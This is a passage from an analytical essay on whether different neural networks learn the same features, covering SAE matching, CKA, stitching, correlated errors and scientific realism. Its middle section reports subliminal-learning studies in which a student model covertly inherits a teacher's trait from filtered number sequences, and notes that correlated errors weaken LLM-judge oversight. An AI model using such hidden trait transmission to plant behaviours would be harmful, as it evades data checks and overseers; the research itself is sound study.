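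Shuffling tests only whether there is any relationship. Text has structure that even an untrained network passes on to its activations, so it also helps to run the comparison on networks with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues included such a control, an untrained GPT-2, in their work on seeds.

### How matched latents are arranged

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired each latent in one language model with the latent in another whose activity correlated best with its own. They then compared the latents' directions, which they had not used for the pairing, to test whether the paired directions were arranged in the same way in both models. The "January" and "February" latents, for example, might be near each other in both models even if every latent points in a different direction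 in one model than in the other.

They used two measures. SVCCA finds weighted combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate most highly across the paired latents, and averages the best correlations. RSA lists the distances between all the latents in each model and correlates the two lists. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The arrangements are therefore quite similar after stretching and rotating the spaces to fit, but the distances agree only weakly.

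These scores describe the latents that are easiest to match. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that reused a latent from another pair. About 20% of the pairs typically remained, and the filtering raised the scores. Comparison with random pairings is a good check on whether SVCCA's flexibility explains the high scores, but it doesn't make the remaining pairs representative of the dictionary.

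Agreement also varied by subject. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 latents about countries in two Gemma models, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). These shuffled scores are much higher than the 0.009 because a few points are easier to fit than thousands.

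### Comparing whole representations

Some measures avoid matching parts altogether. They compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. The most widely used is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. For each network, the researcher makes a table of the similarity between the activation vectors for every two inputs, and adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. If Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the entries for inputs i and j in the two tables, then

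CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Reordering the neurons or rotating the activations doesn't change it, so the two networks need no common coordinates.

CKA also has a chance baseline, which can be high. If both networks produced only noise in d dimensions for n inputs, the expected score would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations usually vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but wider networks can still score higher just because they are wider. A second measure, *neighbour overlap*, mostly avoids this problem. It is the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. The fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for 10 neighbours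 among 1,024 inputs, however wide the networks are.

Gröger and colleagues tested how much this matters for 204 pairs of vision and language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 images and the language models the matching captions, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers, as earlier researchers had done. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in the distances between inputs.

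Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA. The highest of many chance scores depends on how many dimensions a network effectively uses, so subtracting it can penalise some models more than others. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of each model separately. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend. Searching for the best match does inflate scores, but it is still unclear whether overall geometry converges as models grow. Choosing the layers in advance seems safer than searching for the best pair and correcting afterwards.

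The choice of measure can change the result. *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) compared vision models using CKA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. The two measures diverged significantly for 4 of 21 pairs of models, but both showed that transformers were more similar to each other than to convolutional networks. Both measures may be right even when they diverge, because they measure different things. CKA can also differ from measures based on nearest neighbours, since stretching the distances between one network's activations without changing their order leaves every set of neighbours intact but can lower CKA.

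Measures can also agree because they measure largely the same thing. Some researchers had taken agreement between *minimum spanning trees* as evidence of shared global structure. Such a tree connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Shi and colleagues proved that it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and found that these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1, and counting the two as independent evidence would be the mistake that Wimsatt called pseudo-robustness.

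### Fitting a map from one network to another

The most flexible procedure is to learn a map that predicts one network's activations from the other's. Li and colleagues did this with a penalty on the number of neurons used. On average, about 4.7 neurons in one network were enough to predict a neuron in the other reasonably well in the first layer, and 2.5 were enough in the second. In deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks, while the individual neurons within each group differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern among the unstable latents of a single network.

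A map can also overfit. If it has 4,096 coefficients for each neuron, it can usually reproduce any activity over 4,096 inputs, so only its performance on new inputs is evidence of shared features. Another version of the method, called *stitching*, runs an input through the early layers of one network, translates the activations with a trained map, and feeds them into the later layers of the other. If the combined network still works, the first network had the information that the second needed.

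Features may map well from one network to another but not in the other direction. Suppose one network represents shape and colour and another represents only shape. A map from the first to the second could work perfectly, but no map back could recover the colour. Both *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore argue that researchers should test maps in both directions.

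*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models, together with a separate map into and out of it for each model. The models came from different companies and research groups, and each had about a billion parameters. Because they split text into different tokens, the paper compared activations only at points where all four had read exactly the same text. On new text, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance in activations as separate SAEs did. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high for its latents as for those of separate SAEs matched after training.

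Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the dictionary for rebuilding one model's activations from another's. Having all four models jointly select the active latents also guarantees some agreement, and one rival method had higher correlations under that setup. When each model selected its latents alone, however, Ognev and colleagues' dictionary had the highest correlations of the methods they compared. The 96.6% is stronger evidence that the models share features, because a single dictionary would have had to leave out much more if the models had represented largely different things.

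*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE trained on a shared space, with a separate fitted map from each model's activations into that space. The SAE had 32 latents active at a time, and two models given the same input typically had about 24 in common. This was also true of OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. OLMo still needed its own fitted map, so the result shows that the models' activations can be translated into a common form, not that they already had one.

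Perrin could not make these choices, because all his methods estimated the same number. If he had been free to choose a separate conversion factor for each method, he could have made all thirteen values agree exactly, and the agreement would have meant nothing. Searching many candidate values for the closest match would have been almost as bad. If the radium experiment had produced 32,768 candidates, spread evenly over twenty powers of ten, the closest would typically have been within 0.1% of the value from the resin grains. Comparisons between networks can recover some of the strength of Perrin's argument if researchers fix the match, the map and the threshold on one set of inputs and then test them on another.

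### Testing for a shared algorithm

Two networks could represent the same features and still use them differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm for a task. The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, B's activations should resemble A's about as closely as the activations of A's variants do. The score is 1 if B is as likely as a variant of A to be closer to A, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

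Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small transformers whose algorithms they knew. Each network checked whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so an intermediate score may mean that two networks use related algorithms.

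They then tested language models on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Ann gave the bill to", where the next word should be "Tom". The average score was 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but 0.13 between the two families. Other researchers had already found the same division in the circuits for this task. But the two results are not fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components they could safely alter.

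On this task, models of very different sizes within a family seem to share an algorithm, while models from different families don't. This counts against even weak universality, which requires only that networks converge on the same algorithms. But the evidence comes from a single task and two families of models that are fairly small by current standards.

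## Shared causes that make networks agree

In Sun and Toneva's tests, language models mostly shared an algorithm with others in their own family, but seldom with models in the other family. Models in one family usually have the same developers, training text, tokens and architecture, and any of these might explain the agreement. More generally, agreement between networks could come from the world, the training data, the training set-up, descent or the analyst's method. Researchers have varied some of these far more than others.

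### Training data

Developers gather much of the text for language models from the web, often from the same sites, so two networks can learn the same quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that stronger models with the same training data might grow more alike just because they are better at picking up its quirks. Convergence is better evidence about the world when the models are trained on different data, and better still when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images.

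*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether networks trained on different data learn compatible representations. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together two image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet, which is sorted by object, and the other on Places, a collection of scenes. The combined network still performed well, so the two networks had learned compatible representations from different photographs. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and similar patterns, which occur in nearly every photograph, so their features depend least on which photographs a network has seen.

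Another group connected the first half of a network trained in English to the second half of one trained in French, without fitting a map between them. They described each text by its similarity to other texts, and these similarities were close enough in both networks for the combination to work. The two networks were trained on different words, but English and French writers translate each other and report the same news, so the training texts may still overlap in content. A stricter test would train two language models on text from entirely separate sources, which none of these experiments did.

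### Objective and architecture

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the accuracy of a network's labels. It affects which properties are worth representing. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart needs to represent ear shape, while one that only has to tell dogs from cars may not.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. It used CKA to score the similarity of every pair of models on each set, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The average correlation between sets was 0.76, so the similarities on one set only partly predict those on another. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Models trained to match images with text were the most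 similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Only the image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, used human labels. Data size seemed to matter little among large, varied collections, but training on less varied data noticeably changed the results.

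Sirikova and Chan found that their transformers formed one group despite having different training objectives, and concluded instead that architecture is the main predictor of similarity. The two conclusions are compatible, because Sirikova and Chan measured how similar models are, while Ciernik and colleagues measured how well the ranking of similarities carries over to new images. Both studies also used existing models, which differ in several ways at once. Sirikova and Chan's convolutional networks were all ResNets, including versions trained on small images and versions with random weights.

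Shi and colleagues changed only the objective, in a model simple enough for a proof. Two networks learn which items tend to occur together, but with different objectives. As the amount of data grows, the squared distance between two items in the second network, D₂, approaches a fixed function of the squared distance in the first, D₁:

D₂ = 2 × (1 − e^(−D₁/2t))

Here t is a setting called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first network become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. The larger distance is still larger, but no longer twice as large. Each item therefore has the same neighbours in both networks, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks have. Tests confirmed the main predictions in the simplified model, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the proof's assumptions.

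Developers also do not choose objectives and architectures independently of one another. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. If every laboratory builds transformers for those reasons, agreement among transformers could partly reflect the available chips.

### Starting points and descent

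Changing the seed is easy, and the earlier comparisons of neurons and latents did so many times. Shi and colleagues proved that the starting weights can matter even with unlimited data. They studied a network that compresses its input with one set of weights and reconstructs it with another. Doubling one of the compressed numbers and halving the weights applied to it leaves the output unchanged but changes the distances between compressed inputs. In an idealised form of training, the starting weights determine these distances, so they will almost certainly differ between two independent runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this freedom. Two runs may therefore agree on distances partly because both developers used the same penalty.

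A network can pick up another's traits from data with no apparent connection to them if the two started from the same weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this with language models in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

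*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that makes the role of the starting point easier to see. Teacher and student begin as identical networks. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, but it also has a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. The student then trains only on random noise, learning to copy the teacher's extra outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that with three extra outputs, the student classifies over 50% of digits correctly without having trained on any digits or labels, while guessing would give 10%.

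*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's trait, such as a love of owls, slightly shifts the numbers it writes in a way that depends on incidental details of its weights. On this account, a student that shares those details can reproduce the shifts most easily by acquiring the trait, but a student with different weights has no such connection between the numbers and owls. This explanation fits the finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

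It is uncertain how common such inheritance is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it fragile in models with public weights. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about favourites. After LoRA training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from training, but only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. "Artifact" seems too strong for the phenomenon as a whole, because it also occurs in the digit networks without LoRA, but the term may be right for these language models.

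Other results suggest a wider effect, since students can also acquire abilities, such as counting letters, that no system prompt tested in *Beyond Owls* (2026) could reproduce. The *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, adds digit networks in which traits pass between different starting points, according to a DAIR.AI summary also titled *Subliminal Learning*. So a shared starting point makes hidden inheritance much easier, but may not be strictly necessary. The mechanism in language models is still unclear, and the traits in the main experiments were simple, as Nature Asia notes.

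Two models adapted from the same base model are nearly copies for the purposes of a convergence argument. They shared nearly all their features before either received further training, so a match between them is almost no evidence of what separately trained networks would learn. Checking the later training data for suspicious content would not make the models independent.

Ordinary *distillation*, in which developers train one model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't need a shared starting point. The student can learn the teacher's facts, mistakes and ways of dividing up a subject because the text contains them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July,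 Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the Chinese models had caught up as much as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If a Chinese and an American model have matching features, they may not have learned them independently. The Chinese model may have picked them up by training on the American model's outputs, and outsiders can't tell how much of the match arose this way. The web also contains a growing amount of text written by language models, so a developer can train on another company's outputs without meaning to.

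### One method for every network

When researchers train an SAE on each of two networks, both SAEs have the same biases. If both merge "dog" with "animal", for example, their latents will match very well despite the mistake.

Some controls test for part of this problem. Longon and colleagues also ran their comparison using an SAE with random weights, to see whether a large dictionary and sparse activity could raise the scores by themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2 to test whether the structure of text alone is enough to produce agreement. But neither control can reveal a mistake that SAEs make only when trained on a trained network's activations, such as merging "dog" with "animal".

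A better test would use a different method on each network, such as an SAE on one and a probe on the other, and compare the latent's activity with the probe's on new text. A bias peculiar to SAEs could not produce a match, but misleading labels still could if the researcher used them both to train the probe and to choose the latent.

Neighbour overlap avoids the problem differently, by not using an SAE. But it compares whole representations, and two networks may represent the same photographs as similar without sharing a single latent. It is therefore the least informative evidence about individual features, although it is also the least affected by SAEs' assumptions.

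### When networks make the same mistakes

The truth can explain why two networks give the same right answer to a question, but not why they give the same wrong one. Error independence is a condition on cases where the hypothesis is false, so the most direct test of it is how often networks make the same errors. Exams are useful for this test because researchers know which answers are wrong, whereas they rarely know when a report of a feature is false.

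Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

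A rough calculation shows how much shared errors could weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose that each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If one model answers "B", the Bayes factor in favour of B is 0.8/0.067, or 12. If a second model with independent errors also answers "B", the combined Bayes factor is 144. Now suppose instead that both models are wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They are then both right on 70% of questions, and both give any particular wrong answer 2% of the time, so the combined Bayes factor is 0.7/0.02, or 35. The second model's answer multiplies the Bayes factor by about 3 instead of 12.

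Accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that two models' accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. In simplified form, their score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, the score is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and that a language model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. This matters for interpretability because researchers often use language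 models to label latents, and the labelling model may share the errors of the model under study.

Some of these shared errors can be explained by wrong answers that are tempting to anyone and by mistakes in answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will count as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of the "errors" of better models, so they could account for part of the trend. I don't expect them to account for all of it, because a shared company or architecture also makes a difference.

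Shared wrong answers are also only indirect evidence of shared features, since two networks might reach the same wrong answer by different routes. A more direct test would compare the mistakes of matched latents. About 19% of the tokens that activate Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent are not in Arabic script. If its counterpart in the other network is active on the same non-Arabic tokens, Arabic can't explain that agreement, so the cause must be something in the data, the training or the SAE.

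### The case for the world

Despite these shared causes, Huh and colleagues argue that networks are converging because they model the same reality. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on more of a standard set of visual tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were.

Huh and colleagues then compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured neighbour overlap, using the ten nearest neighbours of each picture or caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor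 agreement with much left to explain.

This comparison removes several shared causes at once. The language models had never processed an image, and some of the vision models had never processed a caption, so neither could have copied the other's data directly. Quanta Magazine quotes Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, as saying that the two kinds of model align "because they're both shadows of the same world". (The comparison also included CLIP, a vision model that did learn from captions. As one would expect, it aligned better with the language models.)

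Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to produce simple solutions. These reasons are plausible, but they would apply equally well if the best representation of the data were a poor representation of the world.

A mathematical argument is supposed to close that gap. Imagine that the world is a series of distinct events, and that every event produces one picture and one description that nothing else produces. A network learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. Under some further conditions, the best possible representation f satisfies

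f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

The left side measures how similar the network's representations of a and b are. The fraction on the right compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If each occurs in 1% of observations and both occur together in 0.5%, the fraction is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. If they are unrelated, the logarithm is zero. Swapping pictures for descriptions changes the names of the events but not how often they occur together, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities.

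Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations don't correspond one to one. A description can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. The probabilities are also a difficulty, because they are the frequencies of events in the *data*, and people photograph and write about weddings far more often than visits to the dentist. If pictures and text are skewed in the same way, both networks will converge on the skewed frequencies. The argument therefore supports something close to a weaker claim, that models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the evidence allows this weaker reading.

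### Larger collections and newer models

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pictures. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, so the two can differ even though both are sensible.

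An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give among 15 million pictures, so the models have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and these don't. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap remained stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently, and that broad agreement is to be expected from training on overlapping internet data.

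Shi and colleagues point out that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours among 15 million are much closer than ten among 1,024, so the larger test is harder. This is true, but it isn't enough to defend the claim that the representations are becoming the same. When Koepke and colleagues compared two vision models or two language models on the larger collections, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. One of those pairs, two sizes of OpenLLaMA, came from the same project, so its overlap was likely to be high. Another pair, DINOv2 and CLIP, is a fairer comparison because the models differ in both data and objective.

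The trend with capability has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original pictures to see whether newer models continued the original trend. When capability was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than their average overlap would have. When it was measured in two ways closer to predicting ordinary text, the trend partly continued. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, so it may not be due to a limit in the vision model.

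Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on neighbours but not on distances, and call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis. They also found increasing overlap between language models and large video models, but Koepke and colleagues see only a slight trend for video and none for audio. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours among 1,024 is about 1%, so the agreement that remains after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is "local" only because the collection is small. I find this persuasive. The Aristotelian hypothesis may still hold for broad neighbourhoods, but there is little evidence for it at finer levels.

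Strong models do not always resemble each other, either. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of vision models that were highly accurate but had quite different representations. They found almost no such pairs on sets of images from a single domain, such as flowers. There may be several good ways to classify a varied set of images but only a few good ways to tell closely related classes apart.

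### Captions, photographs and the people who made them

Alexei Efros, who worked on the re-test with Koepke, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He told Quanta Magazine that much of what we see is hard to put into words, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

This objection applies differently to the test inputs and the training data. Matching captions can't make unrelated networks agree, because those networks would still score at chance, but the captions do determine which part of each representation is tested. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so models alone are unlikely to explain how well representations align. A score from captions that describe exactly what is in the picture may not carry over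 to other inputs. Isola accepts that the question is far from settled, but considers the cases where models agree more informative than those where they may not.

Huh and colleagues expected poor captions to lower the scores, and found that more detailed ones did raise them. Koepke and colleagues then tested captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures, and the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that uses the order of all the distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences. Missing details in the captions therefore explain some of the gap, but apparently not most of it. The captions came from Gemini, which had learned from both images and text, and this should if anything have helped the models agree.

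Shared selection in the *training* data is a more serious problem for conclusion C, because it can produce agreement. People decide what to photograph, what to write about and which categories to use for both. These choices affect even DINOv2, which learned without labels. Its developers gathered many of its training pictures by searching the web for images similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet, whose categories come from a database of English words. A vision model and a language model might both separate dogs from wolves because the animals differ, or because people keep dogs as pets and photograph them often.

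These explanations are compatible, since people's categories often follow real differences. But Landau and Keren mainly object that similarity scores can't distinguish between them. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they consider a state that dogs usually cause but horses in poor light sometimes cause too, and ask why it should represent dogs rather than "dogs or horses in poor light". A second network that responded in the same way would agree with the first, but their agreement wouldn't settle what the state represents. Recordings that nobody selected, such as those from automatic cameras in a forest, would at least help separate the effect of the animals themselves from the effect of people's interest in them.

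### How far researchers have varied each source

| Source | What researchers have changed | What agreement survived |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collections of photographs, languages, and text versus images | Early layers of image classifiers, and broad categories across text and images |
| Objective | Many existing vision models, though their data often changed too, and one simplified model in which only the objective changed | Uneven similarity in the real models, and the order of distances but not their sizes in the simplified one |
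| Architecture | Convolutional networks versus transformers | Some similarity, but less than within each type |
| Starting point | Many runs that differ only in seed | Many SAE latents, but few single neurons |
| Descent | Teachers and students in experiments, but not commercial models, whose full history outsiders can't check | Unknown for most commercial models |
| Analyst's method | Random and untrained controls, and measures that don't use SAEs | Broad similarity between whole representations, with less evidence for individual features |
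| Human selection | More detailed captions for the test pictures, but not training data that nobody selected | Agreement on broad categories, much less on details |
| Structure in the world | Nothing in these studies, none of which removed a structure from the training data to see whether its feature disappeared | Not yet tested |

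## What kind of realism the agreement supports

Even if researchers ruled out every shared error and still found the same features in many networks, people could disagree about what exists. Each feature might be a separate item in the network, only the relations among features might be real, or talk of features might be just a convenient summary of how networks behave. The choice between these views depends largely on whether anything else would explain the same results.

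### Would success be a miracle?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by arguing that any other view makes the success of science a miracle. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be astonishing if the theory were far from true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to researchers' explanations of networks, as well as to the networks' own predictions. They consider an explanation in terms of features that correctly predicts the activations at every layer, where these activations meet Harding's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if such an explanation did not roughly match the network's own procedure. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that each network has a unique correct explanation.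 Their example of a successful explanation is an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They admit that some other explanations predict the activations at each layer less well.

The argument is strongest when an explanation predicts something that researchers did not use to build it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six claims that one can make about features:

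1. The activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A given kind of decoder can recover the feature accurately.
3. Researchers have identified the feature's direction.
4. The model behaves as before when activations rebuilt from features replace the originals.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

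Evidence for one claim need not be evidence for another. A false account could easily support the first claim, but it could support the sixth only by chance.

Success is only miraculous if false explanations would probably have failed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by handicapping SAEs. In one version, every latent's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stayed random. A third version could adjust its directions, but only within about 37° of their random starting points. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had found the network's real features, the handicapped SAEs should have done much worse. In fact the scores were close:

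| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How interpretable the latents are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single latents match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less restrictive than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, a direction that moves 37° from a random starting point can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, far more than chance would give, so such an SAE could still learn a good deal about real features. But high scores clearly don't require the particular directions that full training finds.

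Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to support a no-miracles argument, because an SAE can achieve it without finding the right features. Passing a causal test isn't always enough either, since two different algorithms passed the same test on Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

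The no-miracles argument can also fail to account for how rare true explanations are. As in Psillos's version of Perrin's argument, success makes an explanation probable only if it was not very improbable to begin with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a formal version that avoids this mistake, but researchers have little evidence yet about how often successful explanations of networks are true. The argument is convincing for the modular arithmetic network, where the explanation holds at every layer. It is less convincing for most SAE latents, because SAEs with partly random latents can nearly match the results it relies on.

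### Identifiability as a precondition

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the many places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar false discoveries in networks with random weights, but argues that correcting the statistics won't be enough. The deeper problem is *identifiability*. An explanation is identifiable if enough observations of the available kind could single it out from all the alternatives.

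Identifiability can fail in two ways. The main problem for probes and SAEs is *underspecification*, where many different models fit the same activations. The main problem for interventions is *overdetermination*, where a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. If researchers remove one, another may take over, and the first will look as if it did nothing. Restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions.

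Features could exist without being identifiable, since a network might have one correct decomposition that no test could reveal. But someone who claims to have found that decomposition needs a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and there is no such reason if the alternatives would pass every possible test equally well. Perrin's equations met this requirement of identifiability.

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* discusses a theorem about a broad class of models. If two of these models assign the same probabilities to the observations, and the data are varied enough, their representations must be the same up to a linear map, which can rotate and stretch the activations. Real models seldom assign exactly the same probabilities, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) offers definitions that allow a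 margin of error. It uses "statistical identifiability" to mean that training the same kind of model leads to the same representation, up to some simple transformation. This definition doesn't require the representation to match anything outside the model.

What a realist can reasonably claim depends on what the tests leave open:

| What the tests leave open | What a realist can still claim |
|---|---|
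| The order and scale of the directions | Each individual direction |
| Rotations within a subspace | The subspace, but not particular directions in it |
| Any reversible linear map | Which properties a linear probe can read, but not angles or distances |
| Several incompatible algorithms | Only what the algorithms have in common |

### Structure without individual features

Someone who stops at the second or third row of the table is close to *structural realism*. The philosopher John Worrall revived this view in 1989 to explain how scientists can make progress while abandoning things they once believed existed. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for how light reflects and refracts, so perhaps he was right about the structure of light but wrong about what had that structure.

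This fits much of the evidence from networks. Small groups of neurons span similar subspaces in different networks even when the individual neurons don't match, and unstable SAE latents occupy much the same region from run to run. It also fits features that are not single directions. If a network arranged the days of the week in a circle, an SAE could cover that circle with seven latents or with twenty, and neither number would be a property of the circle itself. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* treats SAEs as a useful way to decompose activations, but looks for curved surfaces as well as directions.

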